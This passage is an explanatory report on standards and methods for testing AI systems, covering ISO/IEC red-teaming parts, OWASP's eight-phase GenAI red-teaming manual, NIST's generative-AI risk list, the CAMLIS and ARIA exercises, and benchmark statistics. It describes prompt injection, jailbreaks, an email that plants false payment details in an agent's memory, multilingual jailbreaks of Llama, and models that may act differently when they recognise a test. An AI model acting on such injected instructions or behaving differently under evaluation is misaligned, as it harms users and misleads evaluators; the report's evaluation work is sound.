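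ISO and IEC also define testing more loosely than NIST, whose definition excludes much of red teaming. They count any set of activities that helps people discover or evaluate the properties of the thing under test, and the 29119 series allows unscripted tests. A red team that changes its plan every hour is still testing under their definition. This makes it easier to fit red teaming into the series, but it also means that a buyer who reads "tested" in a report learns very little about whether a second team could get the same result.

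### A separate part for text generators

The series is already becoming more specialised. Singapore has put forward a standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. This is Part 8, on assessing the quality of "prompt-based text-to-text systems", which take written requests and produce written answers. Like Part 7, it is at stage 20.00, and ISO/IEC noted that a working group had prepared a draft.

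The proposal for Part 8 is more informative than the scope of Part 7 because its proposers had to explain why the existing standards were not enough. They argued that the general parts on testing and on verification and validation offered only high-level guidance. They also argued that text generators need a different approach to assessment because their output is "less bounded and predictable". Current methods were fragmented, they said, and developers were asking for common methods so that people could compare results.

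The proposers limited red teaming to attacks that a user can make through prompts, both to get comparable results and because governments and companies mostly do it that way. They left out *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and *model inversion*, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. A chat model's developer may find this division of labour sensible, but it would rule out any red teaming of the X-ray classifier, which has no prompts.

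Even so, Part 8 would not contain a performance criterion. ISO/IEC proposed a qualitative specification without figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Part 8 would still cover systems as different as a shop's chatbot, a program that summarises medical notes and one that writes code. A committee writing a standard for one type of system can therefore specify which attacks to try, but not how many errors are too many for a hospital, because that depends on what people use the system for.

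It is also not obvious which types deserve their own part. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the joint group planned later parts on machine-learning systems that keep learning after release, machine-learning systems that don't, and systems built from experts' knowledge. The part numbers have since changed. The X-ray classifier and the agent could both use models that stop learning at release, and would then come under the same part, although the classifier gives one of two answers and the agent moves money. Dividing systems by how they learn makes sense for checking training data but is much less useful to a red team, which needs to know what an attacker can reach and what the system can do.

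ETRI is specialising too, but by sector. While it edits Part 7, it is working with Asan Medical Center in Seoul on a separate red-teaming method for healthcare, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. ETRI evidently expects hospitals to need more than the general standard. The general parts are still useful, because Part 8 takes its terms and procedures from them, and without a common base each new part would have to define "red teaming" again.

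### OWASP's manual for generative AI

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, started from the specialised end. Its manual came out on 20 October 2026, and anyone can download it. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) covers generative models, the applications that people build on them, and agents. It divides the work into eight phases, which NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described in July from the draft that OWASP had opened for comment:

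1. *Planning.* The team sets objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees on the rules of the exercise.
2. *Reconnaissance.* Testers gather information about the target. They may be able to guess which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. *Attack surface mapping.* They chart every point where an outsider can reach or influence the system, and mark the safeguards at each.
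4. *Exploitation.* They attack. Methods include *prompt injection*, in which text given to a model contains instructions that override its intended ones, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safety limits.
5. *Persistence.* They check whether an attack can outlast one session, perhaps by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether it can lead to actions that the system should not be able to take.
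6. *Impact assessment.* They work out what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. *Reporting.* They score the results by measures such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim.
8. *Remediation.* The defenders get a means of detecting each successful attack, and developers add the attack to the automatic tests that they run on every new version.

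NeuralTrust sells protection for AI systems, and the manual's appendix features one of the company's attack techniques, so it isn't a neutral judge of the result. But the phases would help someone testing the agent with a mailbox. Persistence is one example. A malicious email might at first only add a false note to the agent's memory, such as "the landlord's bank details have changed", and the agent might then pay the wrong person at the end of the month. A team that looked only for immediate payments would record the email as a failed attack.

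One of the manual's other measures, *pass@k*, also suits the agent, because it gives the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

The manual is much less useful for testing the X-ray classifier, which has no refusals for testers to learn from and no conversation or memory in which an attack could persist. OWASP's page *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* describes the project behind the manual as producing guidelines for large language models. Because the manual's writers knew roughly what their readers would be attacking, they could name attacks and measures that a "technology-agnostic" text would have to leave out or confine to examples.

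### One process on two systems

Both OWASP's phases and the public scope of Part 7 include planning, recording and reporting. The table below applies a hypothetical eight-step process of this kind to the X-ray classifier and the agent. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | X-ray classifier | Agent with mailbox and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact software version, with both of the hospital's scanners and the screen where radiologists see the result | The exact software version, with the mailbox, the payment program and the owner's permission settings |
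| Threat model | A clinic employee who can alter images before the software reads them, and wants to support false insurance claims | A stranger who can email the owner and wants money |
| Team | Nobody who built the product; a radiologist and a specialist in deceptive images | Nobody who built the product; a fraud investigator and a specialist in prompt injection |
| Test design | Alter 300 X-rays with known diagnoses so slightly that radiologists notice nothing, and count the answers that change | In a copy of the system with pretend money, hide instructions in emails and invoices, and check which payments go out |
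| Stopping rule | Stop after trying three methods of alteration on all 300 images | Stop after 20 working days, but continue if the last five produced a new kind of successful attack |
| Severity rating | Worst: a changed answer that would lead to the wrong treatment | Worst: a payment that the owner never sees and the bank can't reverse |
| Report | Record every attempt, successful or not, with its date, input and output, and list what nobody tested | Record every attempt, successful or not, with its date, input and output, and list what nobody tested |
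| Retest | Repeat each successful attack on the repaired version, try variations, and check that ordinary work has not got worse | Repeat each successful attack on the repaired version, try variations, and check that ordinary work has not got worse |

The report and retest entries are identical for both systems, so a general standard could include them unchanged. The scope and team entries begin with instructions that are useful for both systems: "Name the exact version and everything connected to it" and "use people who did not build the product." However, the list of components and the specialists differ.

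The two teams' threat models, test designs, stopping rules and severity ratings have only their headings in common, and neither team could do its job with the other's instructions for these steps. A general standard can require a threat model, but the team itself still has to identify threats such as the stranger with the email.

The two stopping rules also produce different kinds of evidence. The classifier's team makes 900 attempts, three on each image. If 36 change the answer, the success rate is 4%, and another laboratory using the same methods on similar images should get roughly the same figure. If the agent's team sends 600 malicious emails and four trigger a payment, the success rate is about 0.7%, but that figure depends heavily on the team's skill at writing them, and a better team might reach 5%. The useful result is the description of the four attacks, because the builder can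 fix the weaknesses they exploited.

A general standard could give more help with the threat model without being split into separate documents. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* uses one sequence of steps, from objectives through threats and attack scenarios to risk assessment, but lists the main threats separately for different kinds of AI. ISO and IEC could include such lists in an annex, but somebody would have to keep them up to date, and the ISO and IEC procedure is slow.

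### Following every step and finding little

A team can complete all eight steps and still do poor work. Suppose the agent's builder gives the job to two junior employees from another department and allows them three days. They send 50 emails asking the agent for money in plain words, and the agent ignores them all. They record every email, a manager signs the report, and nothing needs retesting. The builder can now say it has red-teamed the product, but has learned almost nothing about what a competent thief could do.

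No public text in the series clearly rules this out. Part 2 allows an organisation to accept a risk, and the proposal for Part 8 excludes a minimum number of prompts. The unofficial guideline's *Executive Summary* notes that the existing literature has no criteria for the competence of red teamers and no agreed scoring method. It also cites a finding from October 2025 that attackers who adapted their methods got past all 12 published defences they tried. Someone who works through a fixed list of attacks may therefore find a defence sound when a more persistent attacker would break it.

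Conformity scores don't solve the problem either. In a self-assessment, the guideline conformed to 79.7% of Part 2, up from 20.3% at the start. Closing gaps in the document raised the score and may well have improved the guideline, but it didn't require finding any flaws in an AI system.

The main reply is that good records expose weak work. Anyone who reads the junior testers' report can see that they had three days, sent 50 crude emails and knew nothing about fraud. Without the records, a buyer would have only the builder's statement that a red team found no serious problems. A second team can also see what the first one tried and start with better tests. The guideline starts from the premise that no AI system can be completely verified, so an honest report has to include a statement that undiscovered risks remain.

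This reply is more convincing about effort than about skill. A reader can count days and emails, but a mediocre team and an excellent one that each spent 20 days and found nothing may produce very similar reports. Repeating a test doesn't help much, because sending the same 50 weak emails again will give the same reassuring result.

If an organisation can afford two teams, it can use their records to estimate what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams work independently on the agent. The first finds $n_1 = 12$ flaws and the second $n_2 = 10$, and $m = 4$ flaws appear in both reports. The estimated total is

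$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30.$$

Together the teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 probably remain. This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but in practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. It is still better than treating 18 as the total. To make the estimate, both teams must describe their findings precisely enough for someone to recognise the same flaw in two reports. A standard for recording and reporting could make this matching much easier.

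Someone who can judge the records and is free to reject the product also has to read them. The builder has a reason to keep the full report private, since it may describe attacks that still work, and a buyer who sees only a summary can't tell whether the testing lasted three days or 20. Part 7 is due to include procedures for reporting findings, but the public scope does not state who should receive the report.

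## One list of risks applied to different generative AI products

The public scope of Part 7 describes how a red team should work but includes little about what it should look for. NIST published a list of risks to look for in July 2024. Three months later, testers at a security conference used the list on four generative AI products, including a language model and a tool that makes videos of talking avatars. The organisers also asked the testers how useful the list was. The exercise was a small trial of one general list on different kinds of products, but only some of the results are public.

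### NIST's twelve risks

The list comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a document usually known by its number, AI 600-1. It is a *profile*, which means that it adapts NIST's general advice on managing AI risks to one technology. That technology is generative AI, which produces text, images, video and other content, so the X-ray classifier falls outside it. NIST wrote the profile under Biden's 2023 order, and its use is voluntary. The twelve risks are:

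- *CBRN information or capabilities*: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- *Confabulation*: false content, stated confidently, that may mislead users
- *Dangerous, violent or hateful content*, including advice on self-harm or crime
- *Data privacy*: leaks or unauthorised use of personal information
- *Environmental impacts* of the computing that models need
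- *Harmful bias or homogenization*: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform
- *Human-AI configuration*: people relying on a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it
- *Information integrity*: easier production of content that blurs fact and fiction or serves disinformation campaigns
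- *Information security*: help for hackers, and new openings for attacks on the AI system itself
- *Intellectual property*: unauthorised copying and exposure of trade secrets
- *Obscene, degrading or abusive content*
- *Value chain and component integration*: data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked

NIST's twelve risk categories overlap because it named some after an outcome and others after the source of the risk or the thing at risk. In a footnote, NIST suggests sorting them into technical faults, misuse and effects on society, and it lists data privacy in all three groups. Two red teams could easily put the same fault in different categories.

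The profile also contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Tech Policy Press, 2024). NIST links each action to the risks it addresses and leaves organisations to decide which actions apply. It suggests, for example, that they write threat models, commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk and set minimum thresholds that a system must reach before release. Organisations choose these thresholds themselves, so the profile has no performance criterion of its own.

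In an appendix, NIST says that red-team members' backgrounds are important to the quality of the results and describes several kinds of team. Members of the public bring experience of ordinary life and tend to work best in large groups, while specialists know a field such as medicine. Organisations can also combine the two, or use AI to generate some of the attacks. NIST warns that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable. A team may find that it can trick a model without learning how often the model gives misleading answers to honest questions.

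### The exercise at CAMLIS

In *public red teaming*, people outside the developer's staff test AI systems. At the DEF CON event in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models, which the organisers studied as a single class, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The 2024 exercise was much smaller but had more varied targets. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, ran it at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October.

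The organisers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that they wanted to address two criticisms of existing practice. Developers' own red teams may lack diversity and favour the developer's idea of harm, and the popular lists of risks may be too general to apply to a particular product without more work.

They chose testers through an online qualifying round in September and October, open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled attacked three language models, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and plot spoilers from a guide to films and television. The 30 highest scorers went on to CAMLIS. One of them, who has a PhD in the humanities, recalls in *Red Teaming 2* that testers could often get round the safeguards with ordinary language. The qualifying round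 selected for that skill, so its highest scorers may not have been the best people to attack a video generator.

At the conference, the organisers divided the testers into two teams and gave them a dedicated interface for attacking the products. The testers tried to make each product violate one of six risk categories, and they assessed how useful the list was for each product and category.

Four companies had applied to have their products tested. Kennedy and colleagues describe the products, rather loosely, as office productivity software and mention text-to-video generation and answering questions from documents. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a 2025 WIRED article, identifies the products as Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from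 Robust Intelligence.

Llama is also a model, whereas an avatar generator is a finished system, and at CAMLIS one list of risks had to cover both. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that many organisations, including OpenAI and Mozilla, had asked NIST to separate models from systems in its guidance.

### The unpublished report

The testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Kennedy and colleagues call the results scientifically significant but give no total. They also don't say who judged the testers' submissions, what proof the judges required or how many submissions they rejected.

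At DEF CON, judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 supposed failures that participants submitted, or about 42%, according to the slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* (the slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match the counts). If 139 is the number of submissions at CAMLIS, the number of confirmed flaws may be much lower. Even if judges confirmed all 139, readers would need the number of attempts to calculate an attack success rate, and a count for each product to see which was weakest.

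The two accounts agree on the main design but differ on some details. The Decoder reports around 40 participants, perhaps because it counts people other than the 30 invited testers. It also describes the exercise as part of a NIST programme, while the organisers mention only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

A full government report on the exercise remains unpublished. Several unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant, also unnamed, suspected that hostility to work on diversity was the reason. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

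Without the report, outsiders can't check the findings or learn what the testers thought of each category. The testers' views would have been especially useful to people writing standards. Feffer and colleagues note that Meta had earlier suggested that NIST collect case studies of good red teaming, and the report could have been one of them.

The list may also change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the general framework behind the profile. NIST says in a notice on that framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), that it is being revised. If NIST makes matching changes to the profile, they would probably affect the categories for information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. Red-team results sorted under the old headings would then be harder to compare with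 later ones.

### Categories that fit and categories that don't

In the best-documented finding, reported by The Decoder, testers who wrote to Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati could get it to provide information about joining terrorist groups. This clearly belongs under dangerous, violent or hateful content, because anyone who reads the output can see the problem. It arguably also belongs under harmful bias, which includes differences in performance between languages.

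The Decoder also reports that some categories were too vague to be useful in practice, but neither it nor the organisers' paper identifies them. NIST's definitions suggest some likely candidates. The table gives possible readings of five categories for two of the products, though the testers may have read them differently.

| Risk | Llama | Synthesia's avatar generator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | It explains how to join a terrorist group | An avatar reads out a threat that the user typed |
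| Data privacy | It reveals a private person's address | It imitates a real person's face or voice without consent |
| Confabulation | It gives a false answer to a factual question | Unclear, because the user may want an invented scene |
| Human-AI configuration | It encourages a lonely user to depend on it | Unclear, because a humanlike presenter is the purpose of the product |
| Environmental impacts | Testers need energy records, not prompts | Testers need energy records, not prompts |

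NIST anticipated the difficulty with confabulation, noting that false output is mostly a problem in text and that people may want images, audio and video to show things that never happened. If a user has an avatar read out a script they know is false, the software has done what they asked, but people who watch the video may still believe it. A tester could reasonably record this as a failure of information integrity or decide that the product worked correctly.

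Human-AI configuration is harder still. NIST's definition includes people "inappropriately" treating a system as human, but gives no way to tell when this becomes inappropriate. Emotional attachment also takes time to develop, so testers with only a few days can show that a model writes affectionate messages, but not how months of them affect someone.

Local knowledge can make a category more precise. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran another public exercise, on bias in nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for building new tests. They argue that public exercises bring in people who know the norms where a system will be used, and provide red teaming for small companies that couldn't otherwise afford it. Their argument is reasonable, but several of them work for Humane Intelligence,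 and without the CAMLIS results it is hard to judge how much better the teams in these exercises are than a developer's own.

### ARIA's three levels of testing

The qualifying round was also part of the pilot for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST programme that studies what happens when people use AI applications. The pilot covered a narrower range of products than CAMLIS, because NIST limited it to language models, but much more of it is public. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

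NIST gave the applications three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. It tested them at three levels, which work as follows for the meal planner:

- *Model testing* uses a fixed set of prompts. The evaluators ask for a hamburger and hot dog recipe, then add conditions such as a nut allergy, a budget of $50 or a preference for raw meat.
- *Red teaming* uses people who try to make the application fail, for instance by getting it to include an ingredient that the user can't eat.
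- *Field testing* uses people who plan a meal to suit their own diet and tastes, as ordinary users would.

NIST defined a *guardrail* for each task, a rule for what the application may and may not reveal. An application violates the guardrail if it releases prohibited information or withholds permitted information, so the television guide would fail if it refused to discuss television.

The tasks stand in for more serious risks. Plot spoilers represent private, proprietary or dangerous information, so volunteers can practise extracting secrets without handling real ones. But an application's results on spoilers may not predict how well it protects dangerous information, because developers train models to refuse requests for weapons and few have much reason to make them withhold spoilers.

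Evaluators had seven trained annotators read 508 dialogues and answer questions about them, and had the testers complete questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed. Field testers reported whether they trusted the application and would cook the meal or take the trip. Each source can correct the other, because a traveller may be satisfied with directions to a landmark that doesn't exist, and an annotator who spots the error can't know whether the rest of the answer was useful.

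Annotators often found violations hard to judge, even with the guardrails written down. NIST (2025) reports that when asked 741 times whether there was a violation, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). NIST also reports a calibrated set of 267 answers, with 49 violations and none undecided. Calibration usually means that annotators first agree on how to read a question, so it may have helped. But the two sets may cover different dialogues, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of calibration.

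### What ARIA's scores can compare

NIST condenses the annotations and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. In the pilot it covered only validity and reliability, meaning roughly whether the application did its job properly. NIST published three examples:

| | Trip planner (application A) | Television guide (application B) | Meal planner (application C) |
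|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

These numbers fit a simple calculation. The scores for red teaming and field testing are each the average of an annotators' score and a testers' score, and model testing has only an annotators' score. The overall score is the worst of the three levels. For the meal planner, that gives

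$$\max\left(6.30,\ \frac{3.74+3.05}{2},\ \frac{3.56+2.03}{2}\right)=6.30.$$

Taking the worst level prevents good results in ordinary use from hiding a serious fault elsewhere. It also makes the meal planner's overall score depend entirely on a handful of fixed prompts. The television guide did worse than the meal planner at both levels that involved human testers, yet its overall score is better.

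NIST warns that comparisons between the columns are not meaningful, because each column represents a different application and task. The table therefore doesn't show that the meal planner is riskier than the trip planner. Comparisons within a column are safer if they use the same question. On one question about risk, the meal planner scored 9.00 in model testing, 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in field testing, so an evaluator who relied only on the two tests done by people would have missed most of the problem.

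Two meal planners that went through identical tests could in principle be compared by their CoRIx scores. But NIST is still working out how to measure the uncertainty of those scores, so a gap of a few tenths might not reflect a real difference. NIST is also considering giving some measurements more weight than others, which could change the ranking.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said the programme should eventually suit any sector. Agencies and industries could adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. This would make a score more useful to the hospital or bank that set it, but harder for anyone else to compare. ARIA isn't a certification scheme. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, so other organisations can follow the method with their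 own tasks.

### Turning a risk into a rule

ARIA's guardrails translate a general harm into a rule for one application, a step that is missing from the list of twelve risks. For data privacy, the rule for a program that answers questions from company documents might be that it never quotes a file the user isn't allowed to open. The rule for an avatar generator might be that nobody can copy a real person's face without recorded consent. A tester can check either rule, but each makes sense only for its own product.

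Whoever writes such rules has to know the product and decide what is acceptable. A developer that writes its own rules can make them easy to satisfy, for example by protecting only files marked "confidential" when most sensitive files are unmarked. NIST suggests consulting affected communities about unacceptable uses, which might reveal that the rule misses those files, but the developer still makes the final decision.

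The common list still helps to organise what red teams find. If the document program reveals a colleague's salary and the avatar generator copies a stranger's face, a company that uses both can file both faults under data privacy and send them to the same specialist. But the company can't conclude that a product with three such faults is safer than one with five, because one of the three might expose every employee's medical records.

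## Benchmark practices for language models

A standard can be much more specific when it covers one type of model and one type of test. On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft guideline of this kind, AI 800-2, for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. A benchmark evaluation is automated if no person judges the individual answers. Another language model often scores them, as the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains.

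NIST calls the practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. NIST took comments until 31 March, but the news list of its centre for advanced AI showed no final version by early December.

*Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, builds on the draft and is written for outside evaluators. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

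### Choosing and running a benchmark

NIST divides the work into three stages: setting an objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

The first stage begins with the reason for testing. A bank that wants a chat model for customer service needs different test questions than a government office that worries a model could help hackers. The network recommends defining the ability being tested precisely, listing what the definition leaves out, and explaining why the benchmark's tasks measure it. For example, the bank's evaluator could look for a benchmark that tests whether a model "answers customers' questions about fees correctly from the price list", since "good at finance" would be too vague.

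Evaluators then survey the available benchmarks and read individual questions where they can. They check the number of questions and look for the contamination and saturation that Hugging Face warned about. The network also warns that automation can bias the choice towards abilities that a computer can score easily. For example, evaluators might test whether the bank's model picks the right fee from four options, even though customers need a clear explanation of why they paid it.

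In the second stage, evaluators design a protocol, which covers everything from the wording of prompts to the scoring of answers. They want realistic results that are comparable between models, at a cost they can afford, but these aims can conflict. A prompt that works well for one model may confuse another, so using the same prompt for both can hide what the second model can do. The network advises evaluators to grade all models the same way, but to decide how far to standardise the prompts based on the purpose of the test.

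An evaluator who keeps adapting a prompt until the score rises may only have found one that suits those particular questions. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final score, making it much less precise than a score on all 200. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions in each set usually matters more.

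The advice also covers settings that mostly don't exist outside language models. Evaluators should record the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and the reasoning effort, or roughly how much the model works on a problem before answering. They should also record which company runs the model, because the same model can have different capabilities with different providers. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample.

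Evaluators should read some of the transcripts (the full records of what the model received and produced) before they trust a score. A model may have found the answers online, misread the instructions or refused harmless questions. It may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. The network acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

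For the third stage, NIST recommends estimating uncertainty, considering whether to publish results for each question as well as the average, and making only claims that the test supports. It regards publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The table compares some of this advice with NIST's outline for a general TEVV standard.

| Task | General TEVV outline | Guidance for language-model benchmarks |
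|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Turn the objective into something measurable | Define the ability, and read the questions to see whether they test it |
| Select the cases | Choose a method and justify it | Check for leaked questions, and for scores too high to separate good models |
| Record the conditions | Document how the evaluation worked | Record prompts, temperature, reasoning effort, provider and safeguards |
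| Check the grading | Show that the measurement is valid | Compare an AI grader's marks with human marks |
| Report the uncertainty | State how uncertain the results are | Separate chance in the model's answers from chance in the choice of questions |

An evaluator could start from the right-hand column, and a second evaluator could repeat the test from the first one's records. But the network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a bank whose model scores 90% won't find advice there on whether that is enough.

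### Two meanings of 90%

The 90% could also mean two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind the benchmark might have included.

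Take a chat model that answers 180 of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy on the whole pool is

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{200}} \approx 0.90 \pm 0.042,$$

or about 86% to 94%. If evaluators drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

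This interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's 200 questions are fixed. The only uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently next time. For example, the model might always get 170 questions right, always get 10 wrong and have an even chance on the other 20. Its average score would be 90%, and about 95% of runs would score between 88% and 92%.

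Running the benchmark many times would remove this uncertainty but would not show how the model does on other questions. In the example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy only from ±4.2 points to about ±3.5. A clear difference between two models on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that either is better at questions of that kind.

The same arithmetic applies to the X-ray classifier. If it finds 190 of 200 pneumonia cases, its score is 95%, but the interval runs from about 92% to 98%. It could meet a 95% requirement in the test and still find fewer than 95% of cases among the hospital's patients. A regulator setting that requirement has to decide whether the score or the lower end of the interval must reach 95%. So the statistical advice, unlike the advice on temperature, is useful for almost any AI whose answers are right or wrong.

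### Separating difficulty from ability

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a method that few AI evaluators use, the *generalized linear mixed model*. This is a statistical model of the test results, not an AI model. It gives every AI model an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from the record of right and wrong answers. In a simple version, the probability $p_{mq}$ that AI model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly follows from

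$$\ln\frac{p_{mq}}{1-p_{mq}} = a_m - d_q, \qquad d_q \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $a_m$ is the AI model's ability and $d_q$ is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The second part treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread $\sigma$ that the evaluators estimate. An AI model with an ability of 2.2 would answer a question of average difficulty correctly about 90% of the time, and a question with a difficulty of 2.2 half the time. To get generalized accuracy, evaluators average the probability over the whole bell curve.

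Researchers had used this kind of statistical model on AI before. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on decisions in mass-casualty emergencies, tested each language model on every question under nine combinations of prompt and wording. Its analysis included a random effect for each question so that hard questions would not distort the comparison.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the simple average and the mixed model produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. Averaging repeated trials without a mixed model gave intervals of intermediate width.

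Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had a higher estimated difficulty for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were poor predictors of how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and AI, or that the writers' ratings may be wrong even for people.

A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether logical arguments are valid. When the models repeated a question, their answers were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more from one table question to another. A developer could therefore look for what the difficult table questions have in common. That would help less with the logic task, where more of the variation came from inconsistent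 answers to the same question.

NIST warns that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, though evaluators can check some of these assumptions. It also warns that no single formula suits every evaluation. The choice of method can change how strong the evidence looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared the factual correctness of GPT-5.2's reviews of scientific papers with that of the top-rated human reviewer's. A paired analysis gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, while a mixed model gave one below 0.001. An evaluator who tried both and reported only the lower p-value would mislead readers. One safeguard is *preregistration*, fixing the method before collecting the data, which the network considers best practice.

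### When the questions are not a random sample

The interval of 86% to 94% depends on random sampling, but few benchmarks are random samples. Their creators write questions or take them from exams, and often keep the ones that are difficult to answer or easy to grade. This can make the interval misleading in at least three ways.

- *The questions may be related.* If the 200 questions consist of five about each of 40 documents, a model that misunderstands a document may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, the benchmark contains only 40 independent pieces of evidence, and the interval widens to roughly 81% to 99%.
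- *Some answers may have leaked.* If the model had seen 40 of the questions in training and got all of them right, it answered 140 of the other 160 correctly, or 87.5%.
- *The questions may differ from those in actual use.* The bank's customers may misspell words, leave out important facts or write in Polish, and the model might answer only 60% of their questions correctly.

More questions of the same kind would not solve the third problem, because the formula measures only the error from drawing a limited random sample. With 20,000 questions and a score of 90%, the interval would extend less than half a point either side of the score, so all of it would still be far above 60%.

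Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. Questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, do not test the common sense or adaptability that broader claims about reasoning imply. The bank could get better evidence by drawing 200 questions at random from its customers' real messages and having staff write the correct answers. The interval would then apply to the bank's own customers, at least until the bank changed its products.

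### What the practices leave out

NIST says automated benchmarks are useful when time, expertise or money is short, but can't meet every objective. It plans guidelines for other types of evaluation and has drafted a set on measuring uplift.

The network's document has a narrower scope. It does not cover red teaming, evaluations of agents, tests that need expert judges, uplift studies, or measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. It excludes even automated red teaming, such as checking whether a model refuses a list of harmful requests. The network says that many of its practices also suit agents, but that evaluators of agents must also consider factors such as the software around the model and the isolated environment in which it acts. NIST's draft does cover agents.

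Leaving out red teaming makes sense because a fixed set of questions can't adapt as an attacker does. A model could score very well on a benchmark and still be easy to trick, so even a precise accuracy score can't replace an attack success rate.

Both documents also focus more on models than on the products that people use. After a meeting of the network in December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported agreement that evaluators should test whole systems, but no settled method.

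### Repeated runs and harms in use

Two sets of comments on NIST's draft are about what an average score can hide. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of researchers argues that NIST should make reliability an objective alongside capability. They mean the reliability of the AI system, whereas NIST's TEVV outline uses the word for the repeatability of an evaluation. Their definition covers whether the system behaves the same way each time, copes with changed conditions, and can predict its own failures, as well as how serious those failures are.

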